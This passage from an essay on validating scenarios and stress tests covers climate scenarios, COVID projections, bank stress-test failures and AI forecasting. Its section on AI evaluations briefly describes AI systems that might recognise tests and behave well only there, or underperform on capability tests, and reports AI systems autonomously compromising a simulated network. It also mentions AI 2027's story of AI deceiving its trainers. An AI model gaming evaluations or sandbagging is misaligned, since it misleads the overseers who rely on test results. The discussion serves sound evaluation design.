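In the example, the plan fails in 25 percent of futures. That percentage depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so it isn't the probability that the plan will fail. If they had allowed delays of up to 20 weeks, the plan would have failed in more futures, even with no change in the city.

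Planners can bring in probability at the end, when they have to decide. Suppose extra beds cost $10 million and would prevent $100 million of harm whenever the plan would otherwise fail. The beds are worth buying if the chance of failure is above 10 percent. In the middle box, where the disease spreads fast and the response is slow, the plan fails 80 percent of the time. Ignoring failures elsewhere, the city should therefore buy the beds if the chance of being in that box is above 12.5 percent. Judging whether the chance is above that threshold is a much narrower task than predicting how the next epidemic will go.

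The search covers only the inputs that the modellers varied, so if the model has no input for staffing, the search can't show that the plan fails when half the nurses fall ill.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which cannot be right, because any future with both events includes the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

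If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the whole story has an 11 percent chance of coming true. But it seems likely to readers because each step seems likely as they reach it. Detail is still useful to a validator, because people can check a detailed story for errors.

Readers also tend to assign probabilities to scenarios when the people who made them have not. Four scenarios don't have a 25 percent chance each, and the middle one isn't automatically the most likely. Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the newest emissions scenarios for climate models in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They decline to give probabilities because that would take subjective judgments that the field doesn't share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible,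 and they call this a subjective judgment too.

### The RCP8.5 dispute

The emissions path RCP8.5 shows what can happen when a scenario comes without a probability and readers supply their own. Researchers published it in 2011 as a high path for climate models, with a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It assumed a 500 percent increase in coal burning by 2100, according to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*. Many later studies called it "business as usual", as though the world would follow it without new climate policies.

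In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, which are much less certain than those from fossil fuels, and that energy projections put future fossil emissions well below RCP8.5. The match was also weak evidence because the high and low emissions paths had barely separated by 2020. Other defenders of RCP8.5 pointed out that thawing soils and weakening forests could add carbon that the emissions paths leave out, so a world with lower emissions might still get very hot.

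The new scenario set largely settles the argument about emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues judge that the levels in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", given cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. Their highest scenario instead has governments rolling back current policies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran both through the same simple climate model:

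| | SSP5-8.5 | New high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | 126 | 55 |
| Total CO2 emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 7,600 | 3,820 |
| Central estimate of warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |

The 5 to 95 percent range for the new high scenario is 2.6 to 4.4°C, so dropping the old path doesn't rule out four degrees of warming. Someone planning for the worst has to assume both high emissions and a climate that responds strongly to them.

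Warming under SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7°C higher than under today's policies. Hausfather attributes about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been very likely. A government that used SSP5-8.5 as a baseline would therefore have credited its policies with avoiding warming that was unlikely anyway. A physicist who wanted a strong signal of how clouds respond to great heat could use the same scenario without making that mistake.

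Other researchers had assigned probabilities to projections of future emissions. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* used one set of these projections and found that the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions in 2100 was well below 1 percent. This supports the decision to drop SSP5-8.5, though the figure depends on the judgments behind the projections. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the future could also fall outside their new range.

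### Were the assumptions wrong, or the models?

When a scenario projection misses, either events didn't follow the scenario or the model got the consequences wrong. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub offers the best test of how to tell these apart. From February 2021 to November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections for cases, hospital admissions and deaths, with four to nine modelling teams contributing to each. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of each of two factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less infectious variant.

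In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked whether the real value of each factor fell between the two levels assumed for it. It did for 14 of the 19 factors that they had data to judge. But in half of the rounds, a variant that nobody had included became dominant and made the scenarios obsolete, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The Hub also needed about five weeks to turn a set of scenarios into published projections, which used up part of that time. Omicron arrived so quickly that the Hub cancelled one round.

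To test the models, Howerton and colleagues removed the weeks after an unexpected variant became dominant. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to reality. They then counted how often the outcome fell inside the 95 percent intervals, which should have contained it 95 percent of the time.

| | Combined projection | Median single model |
|---|---|---|
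| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

A typical team's intervals missed the actual outcome more than half the time, even when the scenario was about right. Combining the teams' projections helped a great deal, partly because the Hub pooled their probabilities rather than averaging the ends of their ranges. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another projects 400 to 500, averaging the ends gives 250 to 350, which overlaps neither range. Pooling the probabilities gives a range of about 100 to 500, which keeps the disagreement visible. The combined intervals still missed about four times as often as they should have.

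The separation also showed what went wrong with the Delta projections. They missed both the timing and the size of the wave even though the scenarios had the variant's infectiousness about right, so better guesses about infectiousness would not have fixed them. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and changes in people's behaviour after a quiet early summer.

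The combined projection scored 39 to 58 percent better on a standard measure than assuming that numbers would stay where they were. But it correctly projected an increase in only 24 percent of the periods when infections were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

The separation is imperfect because Howerton and colleagues chose the closest scenarios after the fact. In 18 of 42 comparisons, those scenarios didn't give the most accurate projections, so some of the Hub's successes came from errors that cancelled each other out. Rerunning each model with the real vaccination rates and variants would be a cleaner test.

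### How one country's data reached the central banks

A scenario can also contain an error from a study that its users have never read. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz used regional economic records to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall reduce output. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted the resulting formula for its climate scenarios that November. NGFS (2024) said the change significantly increased the projected losses. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* put the losses at 15 percent of world output by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100, three times the earlier estimates.

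The economist Solomon Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan, then removed one country at a time from the data and repeated the analysis. Most countries made little difference, the Daily Herald reported, but removing Uzbekistan changed the results greatly. In the data, its economy shrank by almost 90 percent in 2000. Without Uzbekistan, according to The Times of Central Asia, the study's projected loss fell from 19 to 6 percent by 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent by 2100.

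Christof Schötz raised the separate problem that neighbouring regions share much of their weather and economic shocks. Treating them as independent therefore makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Treating banks that all fail in the same three weeks as independent has the same effect.

Kotz and colleagues corrected the data, changed their method and posted a new analysis in August 2025. The NGFS told users that the effect on the results was limited. But *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the team retracted the study on 3 December 2025, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The revised version, which the team planned to resubmit for peer review, still finds that damage by mid-century will cost more than cutting emissions, so the retraction doesn't show that the damage will be small. But dropping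 one country cut the estimate by two-thirds, while the team's own corrections barely changed it, so a user shouldn't rely on either figure to set a bank's capital.

On the day of the retraction, the NGFS told users which results depended on the study. The formula affected the estimates of long-term losses from gradual climate change. It didn't affect the short-term scenarios, the estimates for sudden disasters or, with one exception, the figures that cover only the costs of moving away from fossil fuels. The NGFS promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026. A bank that kept a register of assumptions, like the one Jackson and colleagues propose for AI, could have found the affected numbers itself as soon as the critiques appeared. Removing one data source at a time also takes little work, and a validator can do it before anyone uses a formula.

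### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published with four co-writers in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. AI systems take over the company's programming in early 2027 and then its research, and by the end of the year they are far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

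The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly follow, and ran about 25 exercises in which people played governments and companies. It also built two simulations to estimate the key date, when an AI system would first outperform the best human programmers. One extrapolated METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI systems would reach the top of a research-engineering test and how long they would then need to master messier real work. The team set a range for each input, largely by judgment, and ran the simulations many times with values drawn from those ranges.

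In June 2025 the physicist and blogger titotal published a long critique of these simulations. The main target was a version of the time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the total time is

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

After 50 months the horizon is infinite, wherever it started.

| Growth needed | Doublings | Months at a constant 5 months each | Months if each is 10% shorter |
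|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 50 | 33 |
| 1 million-fold | 20 | 100 | 44 |
| 1 trillion-fold | 40 | 200 | 49 |

The choice of curve largely determines the forecast date. On the accelerating curve, the date hardly changes with how capable today's AI systems are or how capable they need to become. titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data poorly and that a graph the team had shared did not show what the simulation produced.

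Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, accepted several of the criticisms, including the one about the graph, and revised the model. But Lifland defended the acceleration, arguing that people can work on projects of any length, so an AI system that fully matched them would have an unlimited time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10 percent is the right figure. Running the simulation thousands of times therefore mostly shows the spread of the forecasters' opinions. The team released a substantially new model in December 2025.

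In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was supposed to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent.
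- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's time horizon, measured at 80 percent reliability, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph.

Forecasters should store the exact prediction along with the code that produced it. In the time-horizon result, the same data make the forecast look accurate or about 50 percent too fast, depending on which line counts as the forecast.

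The overall grade also depends on how the forecasters combine the parts. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75 percent, but seven concern computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, because they are more confident about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI systems will achieve with a given amount of it, and the difference is large. Computing power mostly grew on schedule, while the software test and the estimated speed-up of AI research fell behind. If we separate inputs from responses, as Howerton and colleagues did, the error was mainly in the response. Part of the error was in the starting point, since the team now thinks it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025.

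At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the grade covers only 2025, and METR's analysis of the losses OpenAI released in November 2026 dates the sharp acceleration in pretraining to February 2026, the month the grading appeared. A pace measured over 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to later years.

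Grading of this kind can validate the early, measurable part of a scenario. It can show that a schedule was too fast, which inputs were right, and whether the forecasters are willing to give themselves low marks. It provides much less evidence about the events that make *AI 2027* a risk model. Revenue and test scores from 2025 don't show whether AI systems that do their own research would improve explosively or deceive the people who train them. Someone who expected progress to stall after programming was automated could have made the same predictions for 2025.

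Most of the qualitative predictions came true on schedule, but some were easy, and Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that one was already true when they published it. A stronger test would need a rival scenario with its own numbers for the same dates. If both scenarios predict a test score of 80 percent, the result can't favour either. The useful predictions are those on which they differ, such as how much faster an AI company's research goes once AI systems write nearly all of its code.

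## Fifth step: run stress tests, and learn from those that failed

A stress test estimates the damage that a specified adverse scenario would cause. Bank supervisors have run these tests on a large scale since 2009, and a lot of money depends on the results. Some banks passed and then collapsed, and validators can learn from those cases which parts of a test to check.

### From a recession to a capital ratio

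The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks to see whether they could survive a deep recession and keep lending. It looks mainly at a bank's capital, which is roughly what the shareholders would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital, and a bank with none left is insolvent. The capital ratio divides capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which a typical business loan counts in full and a US government bond counts as zero. At the end of 2025, the 32 banks in the 2026 test had about $1.6 trillion of capital and $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12.8 percent.

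A stress test starts with a scenario. For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) imagined a global recession in which US unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, and prices fall by 30 percent for houses, 39 percent for commercial property and 58 percent for shares.

Loss models then turn the scenario into losses for each bank. For a group of loans, the basic calculation is

expected loss = chance of default × share lost after a default × amount owed

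Suppose a bank has lent $10 billion to businesses. If 15 percent of the loans default and the bank loses 60 percent of what each defaulter owes, it loses $0.9 billion, or 9 percent of what it lent. The hard part is estimating how much defaults rise with unemployment, and modellers have to learn that from past recessions. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* gives these projections for the 32 banks together:

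| Loans | Projected loss ($ billion) | Share of loans lost |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 203 | 17.1% |
| Businesses | 158 | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | 77 | 8.8% |
| First mortgages on homes | 23 | 1.5% |
| All loans, including other types | 625 | 6.9% |

Banks also keep earning interest and fees during a recession, so the Federal Reserve projects their revenue too. In the scenario, the 32 banks earn $719 billion after expenses over nine quarters. They lose $718 billion to bad loans, trading losses and smaller items, which leaves a profit of about $1 billion before tax. The capital ratio falls to 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter and is back at 12.7 percent by the end of the ninth.

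The pass mark is 4.5 percent, and every bank stayed above it. First Citizens came closest, falling from 11.2 to 6.7 percent.

The revenue projection deserves as much checking as the loss projection. If revenue came in 10 percent below projection, the banks would have $72 billion less before tax, or about 0.6 percent of their risk-weighted assets. At its lowest point in the test, their capital ratio was only 1.6 percentage points below where it started.

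A bank's result normally affects how much capital it must hold, even if it passes easily. The bank must add a buffer to the 4.5 percent minimum, equal to the fall in its ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, and never less than 2.5 percent. First Citizens' fall of 4.5 points would therefore mean a requirement of at least 9 percent. But in February 2026 the Federal Reserve froze the existing buffers until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models. Michael Barr, a member of its board, dissented because he thought the frozen buffers were out of date and the 2026 results better reflected the banks' current risks (Barr 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*).

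### Three ways to get the damage wrong

Suppose a loss model assumes that each extra point of unemployment costs a bank $1 billion. In a scenario where unemployment rises by 5.5 points, the bank loses $5.5 billion. Then a real recession comes and the bank loses $11 billion. At least three different errors could explain the gap:

- **Severity.** Unemployment rose by 11 points instead of 5.5.
- **Loss model.** Unemployment rose by 5.5 points, but each point cost $2 billion.
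- **Coverage.** Unemployment cost the bank $5.5 billion, as the model projected, but a fall in bond prices, which the scenario left out, cost it another $5.5 billion.

A validator can check the loss model separately from the scenario by feeding it the unemployment and house prices that actually occurred. Howerton and colleagues made the same separation for COVID-19 projections. Separating the two also answers the common complaint that a stress test's scenario didn't come true. Nobody meant the scenario as a forecast, so a year in which unemployment stays at 4 percent doesn't count against it.

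### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: an outdated loss model

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from US lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law had created their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and directed it to set their capital requirements with a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to build the test, which came into force in 2002. That year, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

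Both companies reported capital well above the requirement in all 24 quarters that the test was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, in a rescue that cost $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt OFHEO's model for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. They gave it actual house prices and interest rates, so any error had to come from the model itself. It predicted that about 0.5 percent of the loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008.

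OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never revised it. In those data, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90 percent of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, that ratio had risen to 16. Lenders had also begun to make loans without checking borrowers' incomes, and the model had no variable for that.

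Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter, using only data that would have been available at the time. This cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half, and adding variables for credit scores, missing paperwork and local unemployment reduced them further. So some of the failure came from parameter error and some from the model's structure.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall 11 percent from their peak, after rising for the first ten quarters, but they fell 18 percent. Frame and colleagues estimated how much warning each repair would have given:

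| Version of the test | When it would have shown too little capital for these mortgages |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Not before the companies failed |
| Updated every quarter, with the extra variables | About a year earlier than mid-2008 |
| The same, with the real fall in house prices | End of 2006 |

Even the best version of the test covered only loans that the companies already held. Loans made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage, and a test run in 2006 could have included them only by forecasting the companies' future lending. Policymakers had considered adding such a forecast in the 1990s but decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits.

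### European banks in 2010 and 2011: a scenario that was too mild

In July 2010 European supervisors published the results of a stress test of 91 banks. Seven failed, together needing only €3.5 billion of extra capital. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks, and in March 2011 its central bank told the two banks to raise €18.5 billion between them.

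The scenario assumed that the European Union's economy would be about 3 percent smaller after two years than forecasters expected. It included a fall in government bond prices, but supervisors applied this only to bonds that banks held for trading. Banks kept most of their government bonds outside their trading books, and for those the test in effect assumed that no European government would default, even though investors feared a default. Supervisors would have found it awkward to publish a scenario with a Greek default, since European governments were trying to prevent one.

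A second test in July 2011 covered 90 banks, and eight failed. Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed with a projected capital ratio of 10.4 percent against a pass mark of 5. That October the governments had to break it up, and Belgium paid €4 billion for the Belgian part. In March 2012, private investors in Greek government bonds accepted a loss of more than half the bonds' face value.

The severity of the scenario explains only part of each case. The Irish central bank's later test used a harsher scenario, but the central bank also had outside consultants estimate the loan losses, which the banks had largely estimated themselves in 2010. Dexia held many Greek and Italian bonds, but it also ran short of cash because lenders stopped renewing the short-term loans it depended on. A test with a steeper fall in bond prices would have shown Dexia's capital to be weaker, but not how quickly it could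 run out of cash.

A harsher scenario isn't always better. Every bank would fail a severe enough one, and requiring enough capital to pass it would reduce lending. Frame and colleagues make this point in OFHEO's defence. But a validator can reasonably ask why a scenario leaves out an event that investors already consider likely enough to affect prices.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a missing risk

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were close to zero. A bond that pays 1.5 percent is worth less once new bonds pay 4 percent, so when rates rose in 2022, the bank had large losses on paper. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss. The next day its depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the day after.

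The 2022 stress test did not include such a rise in rates. *The Fed's 'stress tests' were supposed to save banks* (Tully, 2023) reports that the severe scenario put the interest rate on three-month US government debt at 0.1 percent for early 2023, when the actual rate was 4.4 percent.

Falling rates make existing bonds more valuable, so the severe scenario would have helped a bank like this one. For example, if a bank holds $100 billion of bonds whose value changes by 5 percent for each percentage point that rates move, it gains $5 billion when rates fall by one point and loses $10 billion when they rise by two.

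The way the Federal Reserve designs its scenarios explains the omission. *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland* (Hrung and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how the designers first choose a path for unemployment, then set everything else to fit it. Interest rates usually fall in a recession, so they fall in the scenario too. Hrung and Rothenberg, who work for the American Bankers Association, calculated a correlation of −0.10 since 1948 between changes in unemployment and changes in the three-month rate, and give this as a reason why a plausible story about rising unemployment would probably not include rising rates. But this correlation is very weak. If both changes followed a normal distribution, rates would still rise faster than average in about 47 percent of the periods when unemployment did.

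Silicon Valley Bank wasn't in the 2022 stress test. Its average assets reached the $100 billion threshold only at the end of 2021, and new entrants had two to three years to prepare. Including it would probably not have helped. The scenario did not have rising interest rates, and the test measured capital, not whether a bank had enough cash to pay depositors who all wanted their money at once. Banks of its size could also leave paper losses on bonds out of their capital, so even a scenario with rising rates might have understated the problem.

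The main scenario still has the same gap. In the 2026 test, the three-month rate falls by 3.6 points to 0.1 percent and the ten-year rate falls by 1.8 points to 2.3 percent. The Federal Reserve has run extra scenarios in some years, including one with high inflation during a recession, but it has not used them to set capital requirements. Supervisors can also look for missing risks with a reverse stress test, which starts from a bank's failure instead of a recession.

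### The evidence that stress tests help

The strongest evidence comes from the first big US test, in spring 2009, when investors didn't know which banks were solvent. Supervisors tested 19 institutions and told ten to raise $75 billion in total. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) reports that nine of the ten found private money within the six-month deadline, bank shares recovered, and the price of insurance against a large bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis.

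Barr worked on that test at the Treasury, so he is not a neutral source, but Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found support for the claim that it informed investors. They studied share prices around the announcement and found that investors had mostly worked out beforehand which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares did worse at banks that needed more than investors had expected.

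It is harder to say how much of the recovery the test caused. The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it, and Barr agrees that this promise played a big part. Without it, announcing that ten banks were short of capital might have started a run. European supervisors had no comparable joint fund in 2010, which gave them a reason to avoid finding large shortfalls.

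Large US banks have also raised their capital ratios since the crisis, from about 5 percent to 12 percent or more. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) puts the increase in capital at over $1 trillion and credits both stress tests and stronger capital rules. Nobody can fully separate their effects, because both came out of the same crisis.

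In April 2020 US unemployment reached 14.8 percent, well above the 10 percent peak in that year's scenario, and the large banks survived. Their survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because defaults stayed low after the government sent money to households and businesses and many borrowers were allowed to postpone payments. A loss model that used only the unemployment rate would have predicted far too many defaults. That error would have been structural, like OFHEO's, but in the opposite direction.

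Extra capital protects a bank even if the next crisis looks nothing like the scenario. A stress test based on a poor risk model can therefore do some good, as long as it makes banks hold more capital. That is a reason to keep running the test, but it doesn't make a pass more informative.

### What happens when banks can see the test

US banks had long complained that the Federal Reserve set their capital requirements with models they could not inspect, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published detailed documentation of its models and asked for comments. On 30 September 2026 its board made annual consultation on scenarios and models permanent and decided to average each bank's results over two years. The vote was six to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

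Publishing stress-test models lets banks plan better, because they know how much capital a new line of business will require. It also lets outsiders find mistakes that the modellers missed. US agencies' guidance to banks on model risk calls for this kind of independent challenge.

But publishing a test also lets banks choose assets whose risk it understates. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10 percent in a crisis, but the model predicts 10 percent for the first and only 6 percent for the second. A bank with $50 billion of each has a predicted loss of $8 billion and a true loss of $10 billion. After reading the model, the bank moves all $100 billion into the second kind. The predicted loss falls to $6 billion while the true loss stays at $10 billion, so the model's error doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion. If every bank does the same, they all end up holding the kind of loan whose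 risk the model understates.

Banks found ways to do this even before the models were public. In the late 2010s, Barr says, some of them bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts reduced projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks but offered little real protection, because they soon expired and would have been extremely expensive to renew once a recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

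Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, adds that banks will object to the parts of a model that overstate their losses but not to those that understate them. If the Federal Reserve changes its models in response to these comments, the test will become steadily easier. Barr calculated that the proposed changes to three groups of models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue models to offset most of that increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. Whether or not it does, a choice between defensible models can change the result by an amount comparable to the whole 1.6-point fall in the 2026 test.

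Publication may also make models slower to change. The law required OFHEO to publish every equation and parameter, which Frame and colleagues suggest is one reason it never updated them. The Federal Reserve mostly reused its 2025 models in 2026, with a few changes, while it reviewed comments. A one-year delay is tolerable, but lending standards can change a lot in a few years.

Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital requirements, raise those requirements by other means and run several less predictable scenarios. The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, replied that this would be bad policy and inconsistent with the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the plan to make results steadier, saying that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," according to Banking Dive.

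Once a stress test is published, banks adjust to it, so it no longer tests them out of sample. The hydrologists described by Oreskes and colleagues similarly adjusted their models to the data they had set aside for testing. Supervisors could publish the models so that outsiders can criticize them, but keep some scenarios secret until the banks' positions are fixed, so that banks can't adjust to those scenarios.

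### AI evaluations as stress tests

AI developers and government institutes also test AI systems under difficult or dangerous conditions. Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and safety tests measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it refuses to help a criminal.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the result of a severe capability test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI systems had to take over a simulated company network that the institute had hardened against attack and where it had planted no way in. Both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

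The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the systems' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the systems more access at the start than intended. The first two are reasonable choices for a stress test, because they show what could happen if other protections fail. The extra access makes the result harder to interpret, since some of the success may depend on it.

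The test measures one step in a risk model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two modellers estimate the chance that a criminal's attempt to attack a company with one of these systems succeeds:

| Step | First modeller | Second modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gets around the AI system's safeguards | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Criminal gains a first foothold in the network | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| Defenders fail to stop the attack in time | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
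| AI system can do the rest | 1 | 1 |
| Whole attack succeeds | 1 in 200 | 1 in 8 |

The institute's result supports the 1 in the fourth row, at least for networks like the simulated one. We can't use it to decide which modeller is right about the other three, and their answers differ by a factor of 25. Neither modeller has yet estimated how many criminals will try or how much damage a successful attack would do. In a bank test, the loss model links the scenario to damage, but a capability test has no equivalent.

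The result still matters for risk because both modellers would get zero if the AI system couldn't do the last step, however weak the other protections were. A developer can no longer argue that these two systems are safe because they lack the skill, so its safety case has to rely on the safeguards and the defenders. A budget of $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs at the median price, so cost won't do much to limit the number of attempts. The institute said the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both systems "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber risk.

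Capability results also go out of date much faster than mortgage data. A modeller who used GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would have entered zero for this network, and the next generation of systems would have made that number useless. Even for GPT-5.6 Sol, zero successes doesn't prove that it couldn't succeed, because better instructions or tools might have helped. Two systems have now succeeded in every completed run, so the institute needs a harder network to tell whether the next system is even more capable.

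Coverage is also a problem here, because passing a test gives a developer evidence about only the kind of danger tested. A test on a simulated network can't show whether an AI system would trick an employee into giving away a password, and a hacking test provides no evidence about biological weapons.

Developers can also fit their systems to a test, as banks do, by training them on similar tasks. A system might even recognise a test and behave differently in it, as some diesel cars have. Until regulators caught it in 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI system might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

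Suppose an AI system recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks a rule in 5 percent of the cases it believes are real. Testers would record violations in 1 percent of their tests, while users would experience them in 5 percent of cases. If the system recognised a capability test, it might perform below its ability, and the developer would underestimate how much it could help an attacker. Testers can look for both problems by building tests from real tasks, removing clues that give a test away, and comparing the results with a sample of monitored real use.

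## Sixth step: start from failure and work backwards

The result of an ordinary stress test depends on who picks the scenario, and a bank that picks its own can choose one it will survive. A reverse stress test starts from a specified failure and works backwards to the scenarios that would produce it.

### Why UK banks must test themselves to failure

A few years before the 2008 crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, asked banks which stresses they routinely tested. Andrew Haldane, the Bank's executive director for financial stability, recalled in *Why banks failed the stress test* (2009) that the stresses were very modest. One banker explained that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe test, because after a shock that bad, staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have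 to rescue the bank anyway.

Calm years also made tests run in good faith too mild. The FSA required banks to simulate a 1-in-25-year stress. In 2007, the worst growth figure of the previous 25 years was −1.4 percent, but much longer records put the average 1-in-25-year stress at −3.8 percent.

The FSA proposed reverse stress tests in December 2008. It said most firms had not yet seriously challenged their business models, according to Risk.net's *FSA plans reverse stress tests*. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, now enforces the requirement. Under the PRA's *Reverse Stress Testing*, a bank must "test its business plan to failure". It has to identify a range of events that would make the plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk is higher than the bank is willing to accept, the bank has to reduce it.

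The PRA's supervisory guidance, *Reverse stress testing*, defines failure as the point where the market loses confidence in a bank and the bank can no longer do business. That can happen well before the bank runs out of money.

### Finding the most plausible failure

Many combinations of events could ruin a bank, so analysts look for the most plausible one. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013), in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, write the problem roughly as

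maximise f(z) subject to loss(z) ≥ failure level

Here z is a combination of shocks and f(z) is its probability density, which measures how plausible the combination is.

Suppose a bank faces two shocks, a rise in unemployment (x) and a fall in house prices (y), each measured in standard deviations from its average. The bank loses 4x + 3y billion dollars and fails if its losses reach $15 billion. It would fail at x = 3.75 and y = 0, at x = 0 and y = 5, or at any other combination on the line 4x + 3y = 15.

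If the shocks are independent and follow a normal distribution, a combination becomes less plausible the further it is from (0, 0). The density is proportional to e^(−distance²/2), so we need the point on the line that is closest to (0, 0). That point is (2.4, 1.8), and its distance is

√(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0

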